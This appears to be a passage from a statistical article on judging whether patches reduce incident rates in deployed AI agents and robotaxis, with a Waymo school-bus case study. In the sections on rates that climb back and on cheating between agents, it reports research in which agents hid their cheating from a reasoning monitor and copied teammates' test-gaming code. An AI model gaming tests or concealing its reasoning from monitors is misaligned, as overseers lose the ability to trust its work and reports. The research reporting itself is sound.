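The 54 incidents needed to detect a halved rate would be about 36 before the patch and 18 after. The refund agent's patch was 70 per cent effective against a fault that caused 6 of 14 monthly incidents, so it would cut the total by 30 per cent. At that agent's rates, collecting the 196 incidents needed to detect this cut would take more than eight months before the patch and the same time after it. The comparison is much easier if the company can attribute incidents to faults. It can then test whether the patched fault's rate fell by 70 per cent, which takes about 19 incidents from that fault.

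A longer record from before the patch helps, but only up to a point. Even if the company knew the old rate exactly, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the rate it would have to wait long enough after the patch for the old rate to have produced about 20 incidents.

Often no incidents follow a patch. If the patch had no effect, the chance of this is as low as 5 per cent only when the old rate predicts at least three incidents for the period since the patch. An incident-free month is therefore unsurprising in a system that used to have one incident a month. If the old rate is estimated from an equally long period before the patch, that period must contain at least five incidents to bring the chance below 5 per cent. With an unchanged rate, the chance that all the incidents fall before the patch is (1/2)⁵, or 0.03, for five incidents and (1/2)⁴, or 0.06, for four.

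The predicted number of incidents depends on which old rate the company uses. At the invoice agents' average rate, the company would expect three incidents in the next 300 thousand task-hours. At their current intensity, three would take about 550 thousand task-hours, and if the intensity keeps declining along the power law, about 620 thousand. A company that used the average could declare success after about half the task-hours it needed. If three incidents were predicted and none occurred, the company could only just rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the patch had no effect. To conclude with the same confidence that the rate has at least halved, it needs an incident-free period in which the old rate predicted six.

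### Projecting the rate before the incidents arrive

An operator that can't wait for 54 incidents may be able to predict the new rate from the faults it has fixed. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* sorts faults into those that engineers leave alone (A), those they fix during the observation period (BC), and those they fix after it ends (BD). Each delayed fix has its own effectiveness factor dᵢ, as in the military handbook.

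In the simplest case, engineers delay every fix until time T, so the rate is constant until then. Suppose the faults left alone caused A incidents and fault i of the M faults to be fixed caused Nᵢ. The projected rate after the fixes is

A/T + Σ (1 − dᵢ)Nᵢ/T + d̄h

where d̄ is the average effectiveness and h is the combined rate of fixable faults that haven't yet caused an incident. To estimate h, the analyst takes only the first incident from each fault and fits a power law to those M times. If its shape is β_f (with the small-sample correction), then h = Mβ_f/T.

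Suppose an agent has 14 incidents in 1,000 hours. Four come from faults that the company will not fix, and ten come from six faults that it will fix. Each fix reduces its fault's incident rate by 70 per cent, and β_f is 0.6.

| Part of the projection | Calculation | Incidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Faults left alone | 4/1,000 | 0.0040 |
| Remaining rate of the ten incidents' faults | 0.3 × 10/1,000 | 0.0030 |
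| Allowance for faults not yet seen | 0.7 × 6 × 0.6/1,000 | 0.0025 |
| Total | | 0.0095 |

The rate falls by 32 per cent, from 0.0140 to about 0.0095. Ignoring the unseen faults would give a rate of 0.0070, a fall of 50 per cent.

Unseen faults raise the estimate, even though they caused none of the ten incidents, because the faults that appear in the record have, on average, caused more incidents than expected from their true rates. Ten incidents in 1,000 hours, or 0.0100 per hour, is a fair estimate of the combined rate of all the fixable faults, seen and unseen. The unseen faults account for h, or 0.0036, of that rate, and the six known faults for only 0.0064. The fixes remove 70 per cent of 0.0064, or 0.0045, which lowers the total from 0.0140 to 0.0095. The Department of Defense explains that Crow developed the method to replace a widely used adjustment that left out the unseen faults.

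The example for Crow's method is a simulated system that had 42 failures in 400 hours, a rate of 0.105 an hour. Of these failures, 32 came from 16 faults whose fixes are 72 per cent effective on average. The old adjustment predicts a rate of 0.045 an hour after the fixes, and Crow's method predicts 0.066.

We can check h without assuming a power law. A fault with rate r stays unseen for T hours with probability e^(−rT), and causes exactly one incident with probability rTe^(−rT), so the number of faults seen exactly once, divided by T, estimates the unseen rate. In the military example, six faults appeared once, which gives 0.015, half of the 0.030 from the fitted curve. The projected rate would then be 0.055. With only six such faults, the two estimates are compatible, but the allowance is rough.

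For AI systems, the hardest part may be deciding what counts as one fault. If the company in the worked example treats each of the ten incidents as a separate fault, and new faults keep appearing at a steady pace, h is 0.010 and the projected rate is 0.0140, which is no improvement. That would be correct if the company only blocks the exact wording of each failed request. If the company instead treats all ten incidents as one fault, "poor judgement", the projected rate is close to 0.0070. Incidents should count as one fault only if the same fix would plausibly prevent all of them.

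The method also assumes that fixes introduce no new faults, which is more likely to hold for a redesigned pump seal than for a retrained model.

If engineers fix some faults during the observation period, the estimate starts from the current intensity of an ordinary power law fitted to all the incidents. Suppose the agent has five further incidents from faults that engineers fixed immediately, and a fit to all 19 incidents gives a β of 0.85. The current intensity is 0.85 × 19/1,000, or 0.0162. The delayed fixes again remove 0.0045, which leaves 0.0117.

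A planned fix has no effect until it is installed. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* pages also describe a version of the model for fixes made at different dates. In their example, 12 faults remain unfixed at the end of a test, and the planned fixes would be 70 per cent effective on average. Engineers install only five of the fixes at that point, so the average effectiveness across all 12 faults is 31 per cent.

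### Measuring the share removed by replay

The projection's accuracy depends on its effectiveness factors, which usually come from engineers' judgement. ReliaWiki gives an average of about 0.7 and suggests 0.4 or less for a more cautious estimate. Using 0.4 would raise the projected rate in the worked example from 0.0095 to 0.0114. ReliaWiki also recommends testing a fix before assigning it a factor. An average from earlier engineering projects may not apply to a new filter or a retrained model.

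An AI operator can test a fix more cheaply than a vehicle maker can. It can use the logs of past incidents to restore the conversation and the state of each tool, then run the patched version on the same requests in a test environment with no access to real accounts. Because a generative model may respond differently to the same request each time, the operator should run every request many times on both the old and patched versions.

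Suppose the old version fails in 40 per cent of reruns of each past incident and the patched version fails in 12 per cent. The patch has then removed 70 per cent of the failures. A company that reran the incidents only on the patched version would see 88 per cent of the reruns succeed and might credit the patch with all of these successes, although the old version would have succeeded in 60 per cent of reruns. If the failure rates vary between incidents, the company should divide the patched version's rate by the old version's for each incident and then average the ratios. Pooling all the reruns would give too much weight to requests on which the old version often failed, because these are already over-represented in the log.

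Even with this baseline, a replay can overstate the share of incidents removed. Engineers usually look at past incidents while writing a patch, and may have trained the model on those requests. They can reduce this bias by setting some incidents aside before they start, or by having someone else reword the requests. A replay also keeps the customer's messages fixed, whereas a real customer who is refused a refund, especially a fraudster, may try again with a different story.

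Replaying past incidents also can't reveal requests that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The company has to replay ordinary requests as well to find those, and it needs a great many. If 3,000 of them produce no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If the old version failed once in 10,000 requests, the new one could therefore be failing ten times as often. This makes replay better for estimating a patch's effect on a known fault than its effect on the total incident rate.

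### Running both versions at once

A company can avoid most of the difficulty of separating a patch's effect from a trend by keeping some deployments unpatched for a while. The patched and unpatched deployments then go through the same busy weeks, news stories, changes in reporting and any decline that was already under way.

Software companies do this in canary tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version or a new one and block the new one if it performs worse. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix compares errors in the two groups, including failures to play a title. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that error rates change with traffic and usage patterns. If the rates change by the same factor in both groups, the binomial test is still valid, because it requires only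 that their ratio be constant.

*Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) reports a test at a large streaming company of rewritten code for Android devices. Engineers expected faster playback and fewer errors, but the rewrite contained a bug that crashed playback, and support calls rose sharply among customers who had received it. Comparing them with customers who had not received it revealed the difference almost immediately. If the company had sent the rewrite to everyone, it might have blamed the calls on something else for a while. A patch meant to reduce errors in an AI system can also introduce new ones.

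Some faults appear only after a delay. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a production test in which devices were split equally between two software versions. Devices running the faulty version crashed when they ran out of memory, minutes or hours after they started running it, yet the increase in crashes was visible almost at once. For an AI agent that gradually fills its memory with stale entries, the delay could be weeks. Its operator should compare the groups at equal times since the switch and run the test long enough for such faults to develop.

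These tests were quick because the errors were frequent and the new versions were much worse. Detecting that a patch halves the rate of a rare incident still requires at least the 54 incidents calculated above, here counted across the two groups.

Companies also tend to check results as they come in. If an analyst looks ten times at a test with a 5 per cent error rate and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 per cent. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. One simple version calculates the probability of the observed split if each incident is equally likely to fall in either group, and the average probability of that split over all possible shares. It rejects equality when the average is at least 20 times as large, and the company can check it after every incident. If every incident has occurred in the unpatched group,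 this test rejects equality after eight incidents, only two more than the six needed for a two-sided test that the company carries out once.

If a few accounts cause most of the incidents, a comparison between groups of accounts depends on which group those accounts land in. The before-and-after comparison doesn't have this weakness. For the refund agent, which had 23 incidents in 12 accounts, the estimated variance of a group's total is 2.4 times that of a Poisson count under the zero-inflated model and 3.1 times under gamma frailty. Detecting a halved rate would then take about 130 to 170 incidents instead of 54. Here the choice of model affects the precision of the estimated ratio, but not the ratio itself.

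The company can recover much of this precision by pairing accounts with similar records and use, and patching one of each pair at random. It can also stagger the rollout and use each account's own history. Suppose incidents fall from 20 to 8 in the accounts it patches in March, and from 18 to 14 over the same months in those it won't patch until June, with exposure unchanged. On its own, the drop from 20 to 8 has a p-value of 0.02. But the unpatched accounts also improved, so the patch's estimated ratio is

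(8/20) / (14/18) = 0.51

The standard error of the estimate's logarithm is the square root of 1/20 + 1/8 + 1/18 + 1/14, or 0.55, which gives the estimate a 95 per cent interval of about 0.18 to 1.5. Sixty incidents are too few to show whether the patch lowered the incident rate when the analyst has to estimate four rates. The wide interval describes the evidence more accurately than the p-value of 0.02 does, particularly if the company chose the March accounts because those accounts had just had a month with many incidents.

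If an incident is too serious to leave half the customers exposed, a company has to patch everyone at once, but it can use another type of incident as a control. Suppose that after the refund patch, wrongful refunds fall from 14 to 9, while wrong answers about delivery dates, which the patch doesn't affect, fall from 40 to 30. The ratios are 0.64 and 0.75. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.86, with an interval of 0.33 to 2.2, so most of the apparent improvement may have come from something that affected both. The control has to depend on the same customers and reporting channels but be unaffected by the patch. A new filter on refunds would leave answers about delivery dates unaffected, but a new underlying model can change every kind of answer, so no type of wrong answer could then serve as a control.

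### Version as a covariate

With several patches, or a rollout that reaches accounts on different dates, the analyst can put the version into the intensity directly:

ln(intensity) = ln(λβ) + (β − 1) ln t + g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 when a deployment runs with patch 1 and 0 otherwise, and e^(g₁) is that patch's rate ratio. A deployment's expected incident count is the sum of the expected counts for its version periods. A period from a to b with only patch 1 contributes λe^(g₁)(b^β − a^β). This is the trend-plus-step model with more than one step. It can separate the trend from the patch's effect much better if some deployments run unpatched on the same dates that others run patched. Pan and colleagues recommend covariates of this kind for the model version, the documents an agent retrieves from, its tools and its memory policy.

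Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, account only for whether the developer updates the system during a test. They use a constant intensity per mile if it doesn't, and an intensity that varies smoothly with the date if it does. A version covariate would place the changes in intensity at the updates, but the analyst would need to know which version every vehicle ran on each day.

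The number of covariates has to stay small, because a company with ten incidents and five patches can't estimate five ratios. It could assume that every patch has the same ratio, which gives one estimate of how well its patches work on average, or it could use the power law instead.

In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) tried growth models with covariates on an AI system that they repeatedly retrained. The system was a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and they counted each misclassified image as a failure. According to Zheng and colleagues, Faddi's team first trained the network on 50,000 clean images until its accuracy was high enough for deployment, for example 70 per cent. From another 10,000 images they made adversarial ones, using two standard attack methods to add varying levels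 of noise calculated to cause mistakes. They tested the network on a mixture of clean and altered images, retrained it on that mixture, and repeated the cycle, for example 30 times.

Their growth model assumes a total of ω failures waiting for discovery. In round l, each one that remains is discovered with probability

1 − (1 − h(l))^g, where g = e^(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)

Here h(l) is a baseline probability and the x's are covariates such as the noise level, the mix of the two attacks and the learning rate. If h(l) is 0.05, a covariate that doubles g raises the probability to nearly 0.10. The researchers compared six forms of the baseline and chose covariates by adding them one at a time. They fitted each model to the first 90 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest.

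The models with covariates tracked misclassifications more accurately than those without. The network's accuracy fell when the attacks began, then recovered and improved with retraining. A regression that included interactions between covariates tracked that fall and recovery best. *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023), the master's thesis behind this work, describes the network and the attacks as opponents in a game, with one side trying to minimise failures and the other to maximise them.

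The result supports recording how difficult the inputs were as well as which version was running, since a round with less noise produces fewer failures even if the network hasn't changed. It is weaker evidence that such models can forecast. The last tenth of the data is only three of the 30 rounds, and the candidate covariates seem to have included measures of the network's performance on the same altered images, which nobody would know in advance. The growth model also can't isolate the effect of retraining, because the attacks changed between rounds as well as the network.Uninterrupted testing of an unretrained copy on each round's images would have separated the two effects.

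## Other reasons why incident counts fall

Conditions around a deployed AI system change while its operator patches it, as the attacks did in Faddi's experiment. Changes in reporting can lower the incident count, as described earlier, but the count can also fall without a successful patch even when the operator records every incident.

### Withdrawal after an incident

Customers may switch an agent off after a serious incident. Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments, of which half average 0.02 incidents a month each and half average 0.20. These rates never change, and every customer switches the agent off after its first incident. The high-rate deployments disappear fastest, so the average rate among those still running falls.

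| Month | Deployments still running | Share with the high rate | Monthly incidents per active deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.110 |
| 3 | 745 | 37% | 0.086 |
| 6 | 594 | 25% | 0.066 |
| 12 | 439 | 10% | 0.039 |

The rate drops by 65 per cent in a year even without a patch. If the company released a useless patch after six months and compared the two halves of the year, the patch would seem to have cut the rate by 42 per cent.

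Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a vaccine's safety by comparing each patient's event rate before and after vaccination. *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures* gives two conditions for this comparison. An event must not affect whether the patient is exposed later or how long researchers observe the patient. Withdrawal violates the second condition.

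Plotting the time from each incident to the end of that deployment's record can reveal withdrawal. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* used this plot for patients whose records ended early and found a spike near zero for most outcomes, because some patients died of the event. In a company's records, a spike near zero suggests that customers leave because of incidents.

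In this example, comparing only the deployments that were active both before and after the patch would be worse than doing nothing. Every deployment still active at the patch date had no incidents before it, so any incident afterwards would make the patch look harmful. If the company knows which deployments have high rates, perhaps because they handle harder requests, it can compare the rates within each group. Otherwise it can fit a frailty model to all deployments, including those that left, although one incident per deployment is little evidence for such a model. Comparing just the month before the patch with the month after it reduces the false improvement to about 9 per cent, but uses fewer incidents.

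Withdrawal can also hide the effect of a good patch, even in a randomised test. Suppose the company patches a random half of its deployments at launch and the patch halves every deployment's rate. The unpatched group loses its high-rate deployments sooner, so after a year the rates among the remaining deployments are 0.033 in the patched group and 0.039 in the unpatched group, a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.5. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* examines this kind of distortion in simulated clinical trials, where susceptible patients also drop out at different rates in the two groups. The company should therefore give most weight to the first weeks of such a test, when the groups are still alike.

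### Patching after a spike

Companies tend to release patches after bad months. Suppose a system has a constant rate of two incidents a month, and its operator releases a patch whenever a month has five or more. By chance alone, about one month in 19 will have that many, so the operator has a 48 per cent chance of seeing at least one such month in a year. The expected count for the month after the patch is still two, which is at least 60 per cent lower than the count that prompted the patch.

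Incident counts can fall because of regression to the mean. If an operator patches a system because one month's count was unusually high, the next month's count will probably be closer to the average even if the patch does nothing. The exact test for comparing two rates doesn't account for the first month being chosen for its high count. If the operator uses the test to compare these two months, a useless patch will appear to have a significant effect at the 5 per cent level about 16 per cent of the time.

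An operator that has released many patches can plot incidents by the number of days before or after the nearest patch. A peak just before the patch date shows that incidents prompt the patches. The covid-19 study instead found a dip in the 28 days before vaccination, which suggests that people who had just had one of these events were less likely to get vaccinated. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* explains that the bias is downward when events make exposure more likely, as when road accidents lead people to take painkillers. A downward bias makes a patch look more effective than it is.

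Leaving out the month with the spike removes most of the bias but introduces a smaller one. If the operator patches in the first month with five or more incidents, every earlier month had four or fewer. Those months average 1.81 incidents, so a useless patch will seem to raise the rate by about 11 per cent. Simulations cited in *Negative controls* suggest that excluding a short period before the exposure can overcorrect in medical studies too. *Core Concepts*, a 2025 overview of these designs, says that how well this exclusion works depends on how the event affects the exposure.

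A better baseline is the period between the decision to patch and the release. Incidents in this period can't have influenced the decision, so their rate is a fair measure of the old version, provided the company doesn't move the release date in response to them. *Statistical Advice* (Maher, 2013), a review of Scotland's speed camera programme, cites a study of 906 road sites with a gap of at least six months between selection and treatment. After treatment, accidents fell by 43 per cent compared with the period used to select the sites, but by 23 per cent compared with the gap.

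Regression to the mean also occurs when a company patches its worst accounts first. In the earlier frailty example, where accounts averaged two incidents, an account with six had an estimated multiplier of only 2. Its next count should therefore be about four, a third lower, even without a patch. The same problem arises with speed cameras, which authorities usually install where there have been many accidents. In one British evaluation that Maher describes, fatal and serious collisions at camera sites fell by 54 per cent. Regression to the mean accounted for 34 percentage points of that fall, the national trend for 10, and the cameras for 10.

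Maher recommends the empirical Bayes method, which replaces each site's count with a weighted average of that count and a prediction for similar sites. In Maher's example, a site had 8 accidents in three years, while a model based on its traffic and layout predicted 6.12. The weighted average is 7.55. Adjusted for the national trend, that implies 16.5 accidents over the next eight years without a camera. With the camera there were 10, so the estimated reduction is 40 per cent. This calculation is the same as the gamma frailty calculation with a frailty variance of about 0.52. The prediction has to come from sites that were not selected for their high counts, so an AI operator should fit its frailty model to the whole fleet, not just to the accounts it patched.

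A substantial effect can remain after this correction. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) used empirical Bayes to remove regression to the mean and the trend, and still found that mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York had reduced casualties by 36 per cent.

Another solution is to choose the patch date for reasons unrelated to incidents. Willardsen (2021), in *Effects of Speed Cameras on Intersection Accidents*, studied cameras in Dayton, Ohio, that were turned off, on and off again because of court cases and political disputes. The estimated effect was roughly the same for all three changes. An AI company can get a similar comparison by releasing patches on a fixed schedule, or by using periods when an unrelated outage disabled a filter.

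### Easier work

Users who have had trouble with a feature often stop using it. Suppose the refund agent makes one wrongful refund per 10,000 domestic requests and ten per 10,000 foreign-currency requests. After several mistakes, some shops start handling these foreign-currency requests by hand.

| Requests | Wrongful refunds per 10,000, before and after | Share of requests before | Share of requests after |
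|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 1 | 70% | 90% |
| Foreign currency | 10 | 30% | 10% |

The overall rate drops by 49 per cent, from 3.7 to 1.9 per 10,000, although the agent is as reliable as before on each kind of request. New customers with simpler orders would have the same effect.

The company can check for this by multiplying each group's old rate by its new amount of use:

expected count after the patch = Σ (old rate in group g × new exposure in group g)

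At the old rates, 100,000 requests after the patch would produce 9 domestic incidents and 10 foreign ones. The observed count would also be about 19, so the estimated rate ratio is 1. A company that ignored the groups would have expected 37 incidents. This method needs reliable old rates for each group, so a few broad groups work better than many narrow ones. The company should define the groups by features of the request that the patch can't change.

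Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined safety reports in which Tesla's cars had a 43 per cent lower crash rate with the Autopilot driver-assistance system than with only active safety features. Drivers did 93 per cent of their Autopilot miles on freeways, compared with 30 per cent of the other miles. In a large study of ordinary drivers, crashes per mile were 2.01 times as frequent off freeways as on them. With that ratio, the difference in roads alone would make Autopilot's rate 37 per cent lower. After adjusting for road type, Goodall found an advantage of only 10 per cent. That figure is uncertain because the calculation assumes that the ratio for ordinary drivers also applies to Teslas, and the freeway shares come from a study of just 28 vehicles. Even so, road type clearly explains much of the original difference.

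*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing incidents by miles isn't enough for a fair comparison if geography, road type or operating conditions differ. Waymo's researchers have begun to separate these conditions. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) published separate benchmark crash rates for freeways and surface streets because earlier benchmarks covered only surface streets.

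A patch can also directly change which work the system does. If the new version declines every refund in a foreign currency, wrongful refunds do fall, but customers who paid in those currencies lose the service. The company should count refusals as well as incidents.

### Rates that climb back

A patch may work at first and then lose its effect as people find ways around it. Suppose fraudsters cause ten wrongful refunds a month. A new filter cuts the rate to three, but they gradually learn which stories still work, and the rate rises towards nine:

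rate t months after the patch = 9 − 6e^(−t/3)

The first month after the patch has 3.9 expected incidents, a reduction of 61 per cent, and the sixth has 8.0, a reduction of 20 per cent. The average reduction over all six months is 36 per cent, which understates the patch's early effect and overstates its current one. The company should estimate the rate ratio separately for successive periods after the patch and check whether recent incidents involve new methods. A rise in the incident rate is as hard to detect as a fall. With equal exposure in two periods, it takes about 54 incidents to show that the rate has doubled.

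Fraudsters can also move to unpatched accounts. If each half of a fleet has 10 incidents a month, and patching one half changes the counts to 4 in that half and 16 in the other, comparing the halves gives a ratio of 0.25, but the fleet still has 20 incidents a month. A company that keeps some accounts unpatched should therefore also track the total.

The AI system can learn to evade a detector if the company trains it against that detector. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded agents for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating on their tasks but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Detected incidents can then fall even if actual incidents don't. To measure the effect of such a patch, a company needs a detector that it didn't use in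 training.

### Many incidents from one cause

When every account runs the same model, one fault can cause incidents in many accounts on the same day. Suppose such outbreaks occur every two months on average and each causes ten incidents. The average is five incidents a month, but 61 per cent of months have none. If incidents were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of months would have none, so an analyst who assumed independence would take the first month without incidents after a patch as strong evidence that the patch worked.

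Clustering makes ordinary standard errors too small. Suppose a company records 24 incidents before a patch and 12 after it, with equal exposure. The exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. If each cause produced six incidents, there were only four causes before the patch and two after it, and the same test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.34. Counting causes, as recommended earlier, is the simplest remedy, but it ignores how much damage each cause does. A patch that limits each cause to two incidents would be valuable even if the number of causes stayed the same.

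Cluster-robust standard errors keep the incidents as the unit but let those from one cause vary together. Write K for the number of incidents from one cause. The approximate variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is

ΣK²/n₁² + ΣK²/n₂²

where the first sum covers causes before the patch and the second covers causes after it. If every K is 1, this reduces to the usual 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. In this example the standard error rises from 0.35 to 0.87, and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio widens from 0.25–1.0 to 0.09–2.7. Even the wider interval is only a rough guide, because six clusters are very few.

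Analysts often cluster by account, which works for an agent that reuses its own false memory. It doesn't work for a fault in the shared model, which causes incidents in different accounts. If the company can't identify causes, it can group incidents by day or week. The monthly dispersion correction for the vehicle fleets served a similar purpose.

### Errors that cause other errors

A triggering process models the dependence directly, by letting each error temporarily raise the rate of later ones. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, applied this idea to the perception system of an autonomous vehicle. One module detects objects in camera images, another detects them in data from lidar (a laser scanner), and a third combines the results to locate each object. The third module's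 error rate is

r₀ + Σ a e^(−k(t − s))

where r₀ is the constant rate of its own errors and the sum runs over all earlier errors, at times s, in the two detection modules. Each of those errors raises the rate by a, and the increase fades at speed k, so it causes a/k further errors on average. (The values of a and k can differ between the two modules.)

The errors are not labelled as original or triggered, so the researchers use an EM algorithm to estimate the probability of each, much as the zero-inflated model estimates which deployments are susceptible. In one simulation, each detection module had 0.2 errors per unit of time, each of those errors caused 0.3 location errors on average, and the location module had 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time. About 19 per cent of location errors were triggered. A patch that halved the detection errors would reduce location errors by about 10 per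 cent without any change to the location module.

The algorithm recovered these values well from long records, but it is slow because it compares each error with every earlier one. Dividing the record into blocks and looking for triggers only within each block made it faster. Estimates from blocks of 50 time units were about as accurate as those from the full record. With blocks of 10 units, the estimated number of triggered errors fell from 0.3 to 0.25 per detection error, because the algorithm misclassified some triggered errors as original ones. An operator that analyses each day's log separately could make the same mistake.

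The researchers then injected errors into a driving simulator under seven conditions, running each one 30 times for 200 seconds. Four conditions had constant weather (clear, snow, rain or fog), and in the other three the bad weather came and went. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20. In constant weather, the model was about as accurate as a constant-rate model and the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz curves. When errors came intermittently, it was clearly more accurate than they were.

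That result supports triggering models for systems whose errors come in bursts, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from modelling propagation. The intermittent errors occurred between 150 and 200 seconds, so the forecast period fell inside a burst. The simpler models averaged over the quiet period and the burst, and had no information about detection errors. A constant rate fitted only to the last 30 seconds before the forecast might have done much better than one fitted to all 180 seconds.

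For AI agents, the lack of data is a bigger obstacle than the algorithm. In their review of AI reliability, Pan and colleagues say that the field still has no long-term log of incidents that also records exposure, hand-offs between agents, and repairs.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's experiments provide direct evidence that one agent's incident can cause another's. They involved 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, most of them with a single OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent broke this rule. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

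Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first of two problems, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Part of that gap may be due to other differences between the agents, so the experiments that changed only the shared record are stronger evidence of causation.

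Cheating did not always spread. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate flaw, so the percentages don't carry over to refunds or invoices. But an operator can't assume that agents fail independently if they read each other's work.

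Blocking an incident may not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Similarly, a patch that blocks wrongful refunds but leaves the attempts in shared memory could fail to stop other agents from attempting them.

Restarting agents might reduce incidents even if the patch does nothing. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Installing a patch often means restarting every agent that receives it, so to isolate the patch's effect, a company should restart the unpatched agents at the same time. It should also assign whole teams of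 agents to one version or the other, because a patched agent that shares a record with unpatched ones can change their behaviour.

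## A worked case: Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and may not pass until the bus moves off. Starting in August 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless taxis breaking this law. Waymo updated the fleet that November, and more violations followed. The case suits a before-and-after comparison unusually well because the patch has a known date and one school district recorded the same type of incident in the same way throughout.

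An incident here is a pass that Austin Independent School District police treated as a violation. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor filters the footage, and district police then decide which passes broke the law, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A violation can therefore be counted even if nobody noticed the Waymo at the time. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers had reported none of the violations, and that the district found them when it reviewed its footage after a similar incident in Atlanta.

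### The dated record

Public accounts give exact dates for only a few of the early violations, but letters between Austin ISD and Waymo narrow down when the others happened. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had counted 12 violations when it first wrote to Waymo on 29 October. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19, including five that happened after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates. All 19 happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The software dates below come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

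| Date | Event | Violations to date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School year starts | 0 |
| Mid-September | Waymo broadly deploys a release containing a new fault | Unknown |
| 29 October | District first writes to Waymo | 12 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix | 12 to 14 |
| 5 November | Rollout of the fix begins | 14 |
| 17 November | Rollout ends | 19 |
| 1 December | Violation | 20 |
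| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| 11, 12 and 19 December | Violations | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | Violation after a remote worker's wrong answer | 24 |
| 14 January | Violation | 25 |
| 25 March | Violation | 26 |

The 1 December date comes from Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. For one of the later violations, Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* gives Friday 12 December. That is much more likely than FOX 7 Austin's date of 13 December, which was a Saturday.

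The totals conflict mostly because they have different cut-off dates. The district counted 24 violations up to 12 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers a violation on 14 January. That brings the total to 25, which matches the number of tickets The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 9 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports the violation of 25 March. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gave a total of 23 in late January, which doesn't fit these dates and may be an older count.

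### Rates before and after the update

The ideal measure of exposure is the number of times a Waymo encountered a stopped school bus in Austin. NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for each vehicle. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars have thousands of these encounters a week across the United States (Blad).

School days are a reasonable substitute. I counted weekdays, leaving out Labor Day, Thanksgiving week, the two weeks around New Year and Martin Luther King Day. This gives 64 school days from 19 August to 17 November and another 64 from 18 November to 9 March, the date of the Texas Tribune article. The district's real calendar probably differs by a few days, which hardly affects the results. The article was about a Waymo that had blocked an ambulance, so the end of the second window doesn't depend on when a Waymo last passed a stopped school bus.

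Waymos had 19 violations in the first 64 school days and six in the next 64. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.10 to 0.82, and the exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.007. The next table repeats the comparison for other dividing dates.

| Dividing date | Before | After | Rate ratio (95 per cent interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 14 in 56 days | 11 in 72 days | 0.61 (0.25 to 1.4) | 0.15 |
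| 17 November | 19 in 64 days | 6 in 64 days | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.82) | 0.007 |
| 10 December | 20 in 76 days | 5 in 52 days | 0.37 (0.11 to 1.0) | 0.03 |
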